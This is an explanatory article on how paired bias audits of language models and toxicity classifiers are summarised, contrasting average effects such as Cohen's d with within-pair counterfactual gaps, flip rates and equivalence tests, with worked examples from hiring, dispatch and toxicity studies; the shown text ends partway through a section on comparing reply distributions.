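# Average effect sizes and within-pair gaps in audits of model bias

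## How a paired bias audit works

A paired bias audit tests whether a decision depends on the group a person appears to belong to. The auditor submits two versions of a text that differ only in a group signal, such as a name, a pronoun or a dialect, and compares the results. Economists have long run such tests on employers, and housing researchers have run them on landlords and estate agents. Researchers now also test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Recruitment platforms already use these models to screen and summarise job applicants.

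An auditor has to summarize many small comparisons. The usual summary is the average effect, or how much better one group fares than the other across the whole set, often expressed in a standard unit called Cohen's d. Another summary, the counterfactual gap, is the average size of the difference within each pair, regardless of direction. The average effect can be zero even when the gap is large, because differences in opposite directions cancel out in the average.

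### From text to score

A paired bias audit starts with a set of items, each a single underlying case. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) built four fictitious candidate profiles for each of about 6,000 real US job postings, giving 24,024 items. Every profile appeared in two versions, one with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively White name, while education, work history, age and gender stayed the same. The two versions of an item form a pair.

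*Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues, 2026) is a much smaller audit. It used 30 requests for career advice and placed a short self-description before each, such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional". Eight descriptions combined age, gender and nationality, so each request had eight versions. The comparison is still between two versions at a time, with 28 possible pairs per request.

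Audit results depend on which cue is used to signal a person's group. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites work by Tonneau and colleagues, covering 14.8 million prompts, in which different cues for the same group changed model responses in only partly overlapping ways. Both the size and the direction of the measured bias varied with the cue. An audit that uses names therefore supports conclusions about names but not about dialect, which needs a separate test.

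Next the auditor sends each version to the model separately, with identical instructions, and turns each reply into a score. The simplest score is a decision. Gao and colleagues told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview, which an auditor can code as 1 and 0. A rating, say from 1 to 10 for fit with the job, gives more detail, as does the probability the model assigns to each possible answer, if the auditor can read it. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model whose probability of "yes" drops from 0.95 to 0.85 between the two versions. The decision stays "yes", so only the probability shows the change.

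When a model's output is free text, the auditor must first decide which property of the text to measure. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues counted hedging words such as "might" and "perhaps" per 100 words of advice. Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, instead gave the answers for all groups together to a second model, which rated the strength of bias among them from 1 to 5. Because the second model compares the answers itself, the auditor has no separate group scores to subtract, and the rating shows how strong the bias is but not which group it favors.

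The way a model is asked to score applicants can affect the results as much as the group signal does. The pain-management audit also reports a replication by Vohra and Ravikiran across hiring, lending and medical triage, using applications that differed only by name. None of their 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction, and switching between rating and ranking applicants had effects about as large as the demographic ones.

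Once both versions of an item have scores, the auditor subtracts version B's score from version A's to get the signed difference. For yes/no decisions, this can only be +1, 0 or −1. The mean difference is the average of the signed differences over all items, so a +1 on one item offsets a −1 on another. The counterfactual gap is the average of their absolute values, so positive and negative differences don't cancel, and the gap is zero only if the two versions in every pair get equal scores.

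### Why auditors query a model more than once

A language model writes its reply one piece at a time, drawing each piece from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, describes a model as a family of probability distributions, one for each prompt, where each reply is a sample from the prompt's distribution. At temperature zero, the model behaves approximately like a fixed function, with one output per input.

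The two answers in a pair can also differ by chance, because a model may answer the same request differently each time. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) generated nearly a million CV summaries with random sampling turned off, but still ran every version twice because the software and hardware that run a model do not always reproduce the same output. Staab and colleagues drew three answers per group after finding, during development, that their pipeline had labelled some questions as bias-inducing because of random variation alone. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues drew one answer per version at a low temperature. Their averages over 30 requests can still be informative, but a single request cannot show whether the self-description or chance produced the difference.

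Over a large set of CVs, random variation mostly cancels out of the mean difference but inflates the counterfactual gap. Suppose a model rates every CV 3 half of the time and 4 the other half, whatever the name. With one query per version, the mean difference will be close to zero because chance favours each name equally often. Yet the two ratings will differ by a point on half of the items, so the counterfactual gap will be about 0.5. This is the noise floor, the gap that would appear if the group signal had no effect. If the auditor averages four queries per version before subtracting, the floor drops to about 0.27. More queries lower it further, but the auditor needs separate control edits, such as paraphrases, to measure how much the model reacts to changes of wording in general.

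### What a model allows that an employer does not

In an audit of people, the same person can rarely judge the same case twice. In the classic study, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 fictitious CVs. An employer who received one CV under two names would have noticed, so they usually sent four different CVs to each advertisement and assigned the names at random. White-sounding names received callbacks 9.65% of the time and Black-sounding names 6.45%. Random assignment makes that average difference trustworthy because only chance could have given one set of names better CVs.

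The same data are much weaker evidence about any one employer. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's tabulation by advertisement, about 88% of employers treated the two groups equally, mostly by calling nobody, while 8.4% favoured the White-sounding names and 3.5% the Black-sounding ones. But an employer who called only "Emily" may have liked something else in Emily's CV. Because the name and the rest of the CV changed together, a single advertisement cannot separate their effects.

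More data per employer helps reveal differences between employers, up to a point. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 companies, at up to 125 jobs per company. They sent the applications in pairs, left a day or two between pairs to avoid detection, and randomised many traits besides race, so even the two members of a pair differed in more than the name. Men and women heard back equally often on average, but the gender gap had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across companies, with some favouring men and others women. It took hundreds of applications per firm to establish this variation. Even with that much data, when they limited the expected share of false accusations to 5%, they could name only one company that discriminated against men and none that discriminated against women.

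Housing audits have a further problem because they use human testers. The National Research Council's *Measuring Housing Discrimination in a National Study* (2002) records the objection that researchers cannot assign race to a person as they would assign a drug or a placebo. Two testers always differ in other ways, and a flat may have gone to someone else between their visits.

Auditing a model removes most of these obstacles. The auditor can open a fresh session, submit the same case with only one name changed, and get a second judgement from the same system with no memory of the first. The "fundamental problem of causal inference" is that one can see what happened on a given occasion, but never what would have happened under a different input. Beckers writes that everyone agrees a deterministic model escapes this problem, since running it on the other input gives the answer. He argues that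 the same procedure is correct for a model with randomness, provided it is run often enough to estimate a distribution.

Two other groups, Chatzi and colleagues and Ravfogel and colleagues, tie the hypothetical reply to the particular run that took place. Their method favours replies close to the original and needs access to the model's sampling procedure, which the most popular commercial models do not offer. Rerunning is the practical option for auditing those models. It shows the effect of the changed text on each item as well as on the group, although a limited number of runs leaves some sampling noise.

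### Five CVs

In a hypothetical audit, a model rates each of five CVs from 1 to 5, once under name A and once under name B.

| CV | Rating under name A | Rating under name B | Signed difference | Size of difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | +1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | +1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0 | 0.8 |

The mean difference is 0, so Cohen's d, which has the mean difference as its numerator, is also 0. The counterfactual gap is 0.8 points on a five-point scale. If the employer interviews everyone rated 4 or higher, changing the name reverses the decision on CVs 1 and 2, once in each direction, for a flip rate of 40%.

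These ratings could come from a model that is unbiased, biased on four cases in five, or merely erratic. Neither name does better overall, which is what many people mean by fair treatment, but four of the five applicants would have received a different rating under the other name. If the auditor ran CV 1 again under name A and got a 3, the differences might have nothing to do with names. Five items are also too few for the average difference of zero to be reassuring, since a model that favoured name A in three out of four unequal pairs would still produce a two–two split about a fifth of the time.

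Real audits show the same pattern. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model from March 2026, gave a callback to only the White-named candidate in 871 pairs and to only the Black-named candidate in 904. The callback rates differed by 0.14 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the decision changed in 1,775 pairs, 7.4% of the total. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model they tested with a significant preference for White names, changed its decision in fewer pairs, 1,396, but 953 of those favored the White-named candidate and 443 the Black-named one. It also gave callbacks to 91% of candidates, against 78% for the newer model, which left less room for decisions to change. Gao and colleagues scored each version only once, at temperature zero, so we can't tell from their counts how many of the 1,775 decisions would also have changed in a second run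 with the same name.

Housing researchers debated a similar problem before language models existed. Their gross measure is the share of tests in which the White tester fared better, and their net measure subtracts the share in which the minority tester fared better. With name A in the White tester's place, the five CVs give a gross measure of 40% and a net measure of zero. *Housing Discrimination Among Available Housing Units in 2012* (Pitingolo and Ross, 2015) reports that the gross measure often exceeds the net by 30 to 40 percentage points for the number of homes shown or offered to buyers. HUD, the US housing department, says its 2012 study relied on the net measure because gross measures "reflect a lot of random differences in treatment", but acknowledges that the net measure can understate discrimination.

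Researchers who audit language models disagree about what to report, and have taken three positions. One is to report the average, because bias means a systematic advantage for one group and chance differences tend to cancel in a mean. Another is to report the gap within pairs, because an applicant whose rating depends on a name has been treated arbitrarily even if some other applicant gained in the same way. Nghiem and colleagues argue this for what they call "symmetric instability". The third is to report neither without a control. Yang and colleagues found that switching the patient's gender changed a model's answer on 14.9% of 919 medical exam cases, but rewording a sentence changed it on 14.1%, so the first figure alone is weak evidence of sensitivity to gender.

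## The case for reporting the average effect

Auditors who report the average want to know whether one group does worse than another overall. The mean difference measures this in units people can use. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's study, CVs with Black-sounding names drew 32 fewer callbacks per 1,000 than CVs with White-sounding names. The sign of the mean difference also shows which group does worse. Swapping the two groups' scores throughout an audit would reverse that sign but leave the counterfactual gap unchanged.

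The direction of a disparity can help an auditor find its cause. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, had language models explain unfavourable automated decisions, then measured how positive the wording was on a scale from −1 to 1. For students predicted to fail their final school year, GPT-4.1 wrote less positive explanations for boys (0.37 on average) than for girls (0.44). When the researchers relabelled the girls as boys and changed nothing else, the girls' average fell to 0.36. When they withheld the students' sex, they found no significant difference. The less positive wording therefore came from the label rather than the students' records. Absolute differences would not have shown whether the relabelled girls' scores had moved towards the boys' average or away from it.

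Many audits also disagree about the direction of bias. Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, lists some earlier audits in which models favoured women and ethnic minorities, and others in which overlapping sets of models penalised these groups. Lukk then asked 14 models to assess requests for financial help. When the models rated requests one at a time from 1 to 5, those with Asian names scored 0.05 points higher than those with White names, and those with Black names 0.09 points higher. When the models ranked requests side by side, those with Asian names came 0.067 positions behind those with White names. Lukk's overall bias score, which was between 0.03 and 0.08 standard deviations for every model, averages the absolute sizes of such group differences, so it doesn't show the reversal for Asian names.

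### How noise averages out

The standard error of the mean difference measures how far the mean is likely to stray by chance. It equals the standard deviation of the signed differences divided by the square root of the number of items. For the model that rates every CV 3 or 4 at random, the signed differences have a standard deviation of about 0.71, so the standard error is 0.07 with 100 items and 0.007 with 10,000. The counterfactual gap stays near 0.5 however many items the auditor adds. An auditor who can run only one query per version can therefore still get a reliable average by using many items.

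This works only if the items are genuinely separate. An audit that puts 40 names on 12 CVs has 480 texts, but its conclusions rest on 12 CVs and 40 names. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an audit with about two billion data points. With that many, almost any difference would pass a significance test that counted each data point separately. The paper first averages the results for each entity compared, so that the sample size reflects the number of entities rather than the number of model calls.

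### Two versions of Cohen's d

A difference of 0.05 points on a five-point scale is hard to compare with a difference of 3 percentage points in callbacks. Cohen's d makes them comparable by dividing each mean difference by a standard deviation. Researchers use two different standard deviations for this and call both results Cohen's d.

Pooled d uses the spread of the scores themselves:

pooled d = (mean score for version A − mean score for version B) / pooled standard deviation of the scores

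With equal numbers of A and B versions, the pooled standard deviation is the square root of the average of the two variances. Pooled d therefore compares the effect of the name with the variation between CVs.

Paired d uses the spread of the signed differences:

paired d = mean difference / standard deviation of the signed differences

One standardized effect size compares the average effect of the name with how much that effect varies from CV to CV. Psychologists often write it as d with a subscript z.

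Cohen's d and paired d can differ a good deal on the same data. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, gives an example with ten ratings of each of two films, averaging 8.7 and 7.7. If different people rated each film, d is 1.13. If the same ten people rated both, paired d is 1.50, because people who liked one film tended to like the other, so the differences between each person's two ratings varied less than the ratings themselves.

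The link between them is the correlation r between the scores for the two versions. The variance of the signed differences is the sum of the two variances minus 2r times the product of the two standard deviations. If both versions have the same standard deviation, s, the standard deviation of the differences is s × √(2(1 − r)), and so:

paired d = pooled d / √(2(1 − r))

| Correlation between the two versions' scores | Paired d when pooled d is 0.20 |
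|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 0.99 | 1.41 |

A model that reads the same CV twice will normally give it similar scores, so correlations in a paired audit are likely to be well above 0.5, which makes paired d the larger of the two effect sizes. Some statisticians call paired d an overestimate, arguing that a high correlation makes an effect easier to detect but not bigger. Lakens generally recommends dividing by the average standard deviation of the two sets of scores, but defends paired d when the question is about change within the same individual, which is close to the question in a paired audit. Researchers can also report both effect sizes. *Is “sky” bluer than “grass” is green?* does this for experiments on word and colour associations.

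### Why the usual labels mislead

Cohen suggested calling a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Lakens calls these values arbitrary and adds in *Equivalence Tests* (2017) that no benchmarks exist for paired d. Applying Cohen's labels to paired d assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the paired scores. At a correlation of 0.9, a "small" pooled d of 0.2 corresponds to a paired d of 0.45, which is close to "medium", though the same scores produce both.

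Amiri-Margavi and colleagues applied the standard effect-size labels to paired d in their audit of career advice. GPT-4 used 0.33 fewer hedging words per 100 words for older US-born women than for younger US-born men, with a d of −0.50. The difference between older US-born women and younger immigrant men was larger, at 0.37 words, but its d was closer to zero, at −0.41, because the differences varied more from one request to another. In both cases, "medium" means about a third of a word per 100.

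A model whose answers barely vary can produce a very large d. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 11 models assign emergency calls to one of five priority levels. They ran each version of a call 30 times, varying only the opening and closing phrases. In one scenario, the caller reports being followed home. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 placed the English call 0.93 levels higher when the text signalled a woman instead of a man, with a d of 5.20. DeepSeek V3.2 placed the Mandarin call 1.47 levels higher, but its d was only 2.22. Guey and colleagues used the pooled formula, but they pooled near-identical runs of a single call, so the denominator measured how much each model's answers varied between those runs. ERNIE's d was larger because its answers hardly varied.

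Those shifts were substantial, but the same arithmetic can make a trivial shift look large. Suppose a model scores CVs out of 100 and takes off about one point for name B, and this deduction has a standard deviation of half a point across CVs. Paired d is 2, far above the usual threshold for a "large" effect. If the scores themselves have a standard deviation of 15 points across CVs, pooled d is only 0.07.

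The labels can also make an important difference look negligible. Bertrand and Mullainathan's callback rates correspond to a pooled d of about 0.12, which is below "small", but applicants with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

### Size and significance

A paired t-test asks whether the mean difference is further from zero than chance would easily explain. It divides the mean difference by its standard error, which gives:

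t = paired d × √N

where N is the number of pairs. In a large sample, a t beyond about 1.96 in either direction is significant at the usual 5% level. With 30 pairs, d has to reach about 0.37. With 2,000 pairs, roughly the size of the dialect audit by Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, a d of 0.044 is enough. Significance in an audit of that size is therefore weak evidence that a difference matters.

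The hiring audit by Gao and colleagues is far larger. If its pairs are independent, GPT-3.5-turbo's preference for White names has a paired d of about 0.09 and a t of about 14. The evidence for a preference is overwhelming, though the effect is below Cohen's threshold for "small". It amounts to 510 more callbacks for White-named candidates.

Small audits have the opposite problem, especially when they run many tests. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues ran 224 tests, comparing 28 pairs of self-descriptions on four measures in two models, and did not correct for multiple comparisons. About 11 of these tests would come out significant by chance even if the models ignored the self-descriptions. They describe their findings as exploratory, and their smallest reported p-value, 0.012, does not justify a stronger claim.

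### Showing that an effect is small

A non-significant result does not show that there is no effect, since the audit may have been too small to detect one. Lakens counted 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all of them relied only on a non-significant test.

An equivalence test can show that the average effect is too small to matter. The auditor first chooses a margin, the smallest difference that would matter, say 0.1 rating points in either direction. The auditor then runs two one-sided tests to see whether the data rule out a difference below −0.1 and a difference above +0.1. If the data rule out both, the auditor can conclude that the average effect is smaller than the margin. Checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the mean difference lies entirely inside the margin gives the same answer more quickly. A tiny effect can pass this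 test and still be significantly different from zero. The counterfactual gap has no equally simple test, because noise keeps it above zero even when the name has no effect.

An equivalence margin has to be in the same units as the effect it is compared with. *Evaluating Bias in Chinese Large Language Models across Tasks and Registers* (2026) reports a mean difference of −0.125 on a five-point scale, with a 90% interval from −0.3006 to +0.0506. The margin was 0.3, so the equivalence test failed by less than a thousandth of a point, and the paper does not claim equivalence. It also notes that the margin came from a threshold in standard deviations, which is not the same as 0.3 points on the scale.

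### Hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, used equivalence tests to check whether Lukk's reversal between rating and ranking also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. In each domain they combined 12 fictional profiles with 40 names that signalled race and gender. Five models (Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated each profile from 1 to 5, made a yes/no decision on it, and ranked profiles in lists of four. The study made 40,726 requests, including follow-up experiments.

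When four candidates had identical profiles and different names, the models ranked them equally every time. They did the same when the candidates differed only in a detail such as a hobby, so the ties are weak evidence about the effect of race. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore disguised the comparison by estimating the ranking effects from lists of profiles that differed in quality. They rotated the names so that each racial group had each level of quality and each place in the list equally often.

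In hiring, profiles with Black names received ratings 0.047 points higher than those with White names (95% interval 0.002 to 0.092), about half the advantage Lukk found. The models shortlisted 56% of candidates, and the callback gap was −0.2 percentage points (−0.5 to +0.2). In the rankings, the difference was 0.03 positions (−0.15 to +0.20). These three results are among 36 planned comparisons, none of which remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The main test, chosen in advance, was whether the Black–White difference in hiring changed between rating and ranking. The change was 0.01 standard deviations (−0.15 to +0.17). This interval is wide enough to include a reversal of the size Lukk reported, a limitation acknowledged in the paper.

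The equivalence tests were more conclusive. Vohra and Ravikiran took their margins from Lukk's results, 0.090 rating points and 0.067 rank positions. For hiring ratings, the 90% interval reached 0.084, just inside the margin, so they could rule out an advantage as large as Lukk's but not a smaller one. The estimate for lending was almost the same as for hiring, at 0.045 points (0.016 to 0.074), while the estimate for triage was 0.003. They concede that a reader could take the hiring and lending results as a small, consistent advantage for Black names when models rate applicants one at a time.

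For hiring rankings, the original 150 lists were too few to pass the equivalence test. Vohra and Ravikiran added 600 more, and under the same analysis the 95% interval narrowed from between −0.090 and +0.134 to between −0.044 and +0.060. Having five times as many lists cut its width by slightly more than half, as the square-root rule predicts. The 90% interval then extended no further than 0.052 positions from zero, which is inside the margin. They decided to collect the extra lists after seeing the first result, so this is weaker evidence than a test planned from the start. The smallest ranking effects they could reliably detect were 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in triage, so a penalty of 0.067 could have gone unnoticed in either.

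They also planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings to see whether their method would find them. It estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, one of 0.25 as 0.19, and one of 0.10 as 0.08, though the interval for the last included zero. When they reran Lukk's own aid requests on the five models, both effects pointed in the same direction as before, again with intervals that included zero. The reversal may depend on something in those requests, but the data are too imprecise to establish that.

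One side experiment shows how any average can mislead. With a reworded rating instruction, Black names appeared to score 0.32 points lower than White names, but the schedule had accidentally put Black names on weaker applications more often. When names were compared on the same applications, the wording effect shrank to 0.01 points. A larger sample with the same flaw would have made the estimate more precise but no more accurate. The largest effect measured came from being listed first, which was worth 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect on rankings was 0.049 standard deviations, though the difference between the two effects was within the range of chance.

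### What an average leaves out

Passing an equivalence test shows only that the average difference is within the chosen margin, so we can't infer from it how many applicants a name affects. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini's callback rates for the two groups were almost equal. If the pairs are independent, the 90% interval for the difference runs from about 0.15 percentage points in favour of White-named candidates to 0.43 in favour of Black-named ones, which would pass with a margin of half a point. Yet the model's decision differed between the two candidates in 7.4% of pairs.

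An average also depends on the mix of items. In the police-dispatch audit, Guey and colleagues found almost no differences on calls about violence in progress, which the models gave the same high priority whoever was involved. The differences came from ambiguous calls, such as a report of someone loitering near a monument. An audit with more calls about violence in progress would have produced a smaller average for the same models. Separate averages for each type of call avoid this, provided there are enough calls of each type.

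Defenders of the average can reply that some of these faults come from Cohen's d, not the mean. A raw mean difference, which Amiri-Margavi and colleagues report with a confidence interval alongside d, is measured in words or rating points, so it isn't inflated when a model's outputs vary little. Readers can use the width of the interval to tell a small effect from one the audit could not measure.

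If the auditor also reports the standard deviation of the signed differences, readers can recover some of the information about individual pairs. For yes/no decisions, every signed difference is +1, 0 or −1, so the square of the standard deviation plus the square of the mean difference equals the flip rate. For GPT-5.4-mini, the standard deviation is about 0.27, and its square gives the 7.4% flip rate. For ratings, the same sum gives the average squared difference, whose square root is an upper limit on the counterfactual gap. Neither calculation separates changes caused by the name from changes that would appear if the auditor ran the same CV twice.

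## The case for measuring the gap within each pair

In Gao and colleagues' hiring audit, GPT-5.4-mini's average effect was close to zero because decisions that favoured White-named candidates almost cancelled out those that favoured Black-named ones. Auditors who prefer to measure the gap within each pair object to that cancellation. They argue that a candidate who misses an interview because of a name is not helped when someone else, applying for a different job, gains one for the same reason. They believe each applicant is entitled to the decision that the same CV would have received under the other name, so an audit should count every case where the two decisions differ.

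### Fairness to individuals

Computer scientists distinguish fairness to groups from fairness to individuals. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, define the second as treating similar people similarly. Their definition starts from a measure of how different two people are for the task at hand, d(x, y), which is 0 for people who are alike and 1 for people who are very different. A classifier M assigns each person a probability of each outcome. It is fair if, for every two people x and y,

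D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where D is the distance between the two sets of probabilities. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of approval may differ by at most 10 percentage points.

Dwork and colleagues contrast this with statistical parity, a group standard that requires the people who get a given decision to have the same demographic make-up as the population. They show that a firm can meet this standard while the outcome is "blatantly unfair" to an individual. For example, a firm might do business with less suitable members of a protected group, possibly to prove a point. It could then meet the standard even though the group's more suitable members lost out.

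The hard part of this approach, as its inventors admit, is justifying the distance measure. A paired audit largely avoids this problem because the auditor doesn't have to judge how similar two different applicants are. The two versions of an item describe the same case, so if the group signal is irrelevant to the task, the distance between them is zero and the model should give both the same probabilities.

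Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, compare each person with the same person in an imagined world. A decision is fair to someone if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. For a person with attributes x in group a, a prediction Ŷ is counterfactually fair if

P(Ŷ = y in the actual group a, given x and a) = P(Ŷ = y in another group a′, given x and a)

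for every outcome y and every other group a′. Both sides of the equation concern the same person, which is why Kusner and colleagues stress that the definition works at the level of the individual. Comparing two different people with the same recorded attributes would not be enough.

In their imagined world, changing a person's race can also change other things about that person. In one example, aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do members of a certain race, who are no more likely than anyone else to drive aggressively or have accidents. A driver of that race might have chosen a different colour if they had belonged to another race. An insurer that charges more for red cars therefore fails the test, even if it never records anyone's race.

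Swapping the name on a form leaves other details, such as the colour of a car, unchanged. A model could therefore pass a name-swap audit and still penalise a postcode or a hobby that is more common in one group. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) tries to reduce this problem for records in tables. In one of its two sets of pairs, a language model also changes any other features that it classes as affected by the person's group.

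### Calculating the gap

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, turned the idea into a measurement for text. They studied classifiers that score online comments from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic). The calculation has four steps:

1. Take a comment that contains a term from a fixed list of identity terms, such as "gay", and make a copy for every other term on the list, such as "straight". Comments with no identity term drop out.
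2. Score the original and each copy, and take the absolute difference between the original's score and each copy's.
3. Average these differences within the comment.
4. Average the results over all comments.

In symbols, with f for the classifier's score, x for a comment and x′ for one of its altered copies:

gap for x = average over all x′ of |f(x) − f(x′)|

Suppose a comment scores 0.30 and its three copies score 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50. The absolute differences are 0.20, 0.10 and 0.20, so the gap for this comment is their average, 0.17. The signed differences (original minus copy) average −0.03. Averaging within each comment first gives every comment equal weight, regardless of how many substitutions are possible.

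When each item has only two versions, this reduces to the counterfactual gap:

G = (|D₁| + |D₂| + … + |Dₙ|) / n

Here each D is the signed difference for one item. Kondapally and colleagues apply this version to ratings from 1 to 5 because opposite differences can cancel in Cohen's d. Interpreting G as bias assumes that the group signal caused every difference. Yang and colleagues point out that earlier benchmarks made this assumption without stating it.

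The mean difference M uses the same differences but keeps their signs. G is therefore never smaller than the size of M, and the two are equal only when no two differences point in opposite directions. Differences in favour of version A contribute (G + M)/2 to G, and those in favour of version B contribute (G − M)/2. For GPT-5.4-mini, G is 7.39% and M is −0.14 percentage points, so 3.63% of pairs differ in favour of the White-named candidate and 3.76% in favour of the Black-named one.

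The gap G used by Garg and colleagues is an average, so it can be small even when a rare pair has very different scores. If a classifier gives both texts the same score in 99 pairs but scores the texts in the hundredth pair 0.98 and 0.02, G is still below 0.01. Their definition of counterfactual fairness is stricter, because it requires the difference to stay within a chosen tolerance for every text and every substitution.

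### Identity terms in toxicity scores

Those two scores come from the baseline classifier that Garg and colleagues tested in 2018. It rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. Words such as "gay" appear relatively often in the toxic comments used to train such systems, and the classifier had learned to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity.

The researchers trained neural networks on Wikipedia comments from a set of 160,000 that human raters had marked as toxic or not. They then measured the gap on short comments from another forum. They used 35 identity terms in training and held back 12 others to test whether any improvement carried over to terms not used in training. They tried three remedies. Blinding replaces every identity term with the same placeholder. Augmentation adds altered copies of comments to the training data, with the same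 labels as the originals. Logit pairing penalises the classifier during training whenever its raw scores for a comment and an altered copy differ.

The first two columns of figures show the counterfactual gap on non-toxic comments. The other two show how much the classifier's accuracy differs between groups, averaged over all pairs of identity terms. The true positive rate is the share of toxic comments the classifier catches, and the true negative rate is the share of non-toxic comments it lets through.

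| Classifier | Gap, terms used in training | Gap, held-out terms | Difference in true positive rate | Difference in true negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.082 | 0.084 |
| Blinding | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.114 | 0.039 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.083 | 0.065 |
| Logit pairing, weak penalty | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.078 | 0.058 |
| Logit pairing, strong penalty | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.112 | 0.041 |

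Blinding and strong logit pairing almost eliminated the gap for the terms used in training. For the held-out terms, the gap fell at best from 0.091 to 0.076. An auditor who tested only the training terms would conclude that the problem had gone away.

Blinding also had mixed effects on fairness between groups. The difference in true negative rates more than halved, but the difference in true positive rates rose from 0.082 to 0.114, so the classifier caught toxic comments less evenly across groups. A classifier can give both versions of every pair the same score and still be more accurate on comments about one group than another, because people write different things about different groups. Part of the loss came from comments that are toxic only because of the group they name, for which equal scores may be the wrong goal.

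A pair can also have no gap when both scores are wrong. The blinded classifier gave "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" the same score, 0.61, which is above the 0.5 threshold for calling a comment toxic. The classifier trained with strong logit pairing gave both sentences 0.14. The gap is zero in both cases, but only the second classifier is right. Dwork and colleagues had noted that a classifier that gives everyone the same probabilities always satisfies their condition. Supporters of the gap don't offer it as a measure of accuracy, so an auditor has to measure accuracy separately. In this experiment, the classifiers' overall ability to rank toxic comments above harmless ones barely changed, so an auditor would not have found the problem from that measure alone either.

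### Average shifts and ranges on the same comments

Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, reported both signed and unsigned measures. They took 1,000 comments from each of four online sources and replaced a pronoun in each with the names of controversial public figures, one at a time. They assumed that a toxicity score should not normally depend on who the comment is about, though they acknowledged that comparing someone to Hitler is different from comparing them to Gandhi. The classifier they tested scored "I hate Justin Timberlake" 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" 0.69.

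Their signed measure is the average change in score when a particular name replaces the pronoun. On Reddit comments, it ran from almost −0.02 for some names to just over +0.03 for others. Their main unsigned measure is the range within each comment (the highest score any name produced minus the lowest), averaged over comments. This was 0.107 on Reddit and above 0.10 on all four sources.

A range over many names will usually be wider than the gap between two of them, so 0.107 is not directly comparable with a counterfactual gap. But it does show that averaging by name cancelled out much of the variation between comments. If the same two names had produced the highest and lowest scores in every comment, the average range would have equalled the distance between their average shifts, about 0.05. The actual range was about twice as wide, so the most and least toxic-seeming names must have changed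 from one comment to the next.

The size of the shift also had a correlation of −0.48 with the comment's original toxicity score, so names mattered more in mild comments than in highly toxic ones. The gap therefore depends on the mix of items, as the average does.

To see how often a name changed the label, Prabhakaran and colleagues listed the comments that the classifier labeled toxic with the pronoun and those it labeled toxic with a particular name in its place. They divided the number of comments on only one of these lists by the number on at least one. The average over names was between 0.10 and 0.40, depending on the threshold for labeling a comment toxic. They interpret this to mean that roughly 10–40% of toxic labels could flip.

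This is much larger than a flip rate would be, because the denominator leaves out comments labeled non-toxic in both versions. Suppose a classifier labels 100 of 1,000 comments toxic in each version, and 90 comments are labeled toxic in both. Then 20 comments change label, and 110 are labeled toxic in at least one version. The measure used by Prabhakaran and colleagues is 20 out of 110, or 18%, while the flip rate is 20 out of 1,000, or 2%.

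### Comparing distributions of replies

A toxicity classifier gives each text a single score, but a language model can continue the same prompt in many ways. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, extended the gap to cover many continuations. They had GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, write 1,000 continuations of a sentence about a friend who was a baker and 1,000 of the same sentence with an accountant instead. A second system scored the sentiment of each continuation from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive).

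They then compared the two sets of scores using the Wasserstein-1 distance. For any cut-off between 0 and 1, one can find the share of continuations that score above it for each occupation and take the absolute difference between the two shares. The distance is the average of that difference over all cut-offs:

W₁ = average over all cut-offs τ of |P(baker score > τ) − P(accountant score > τ)|

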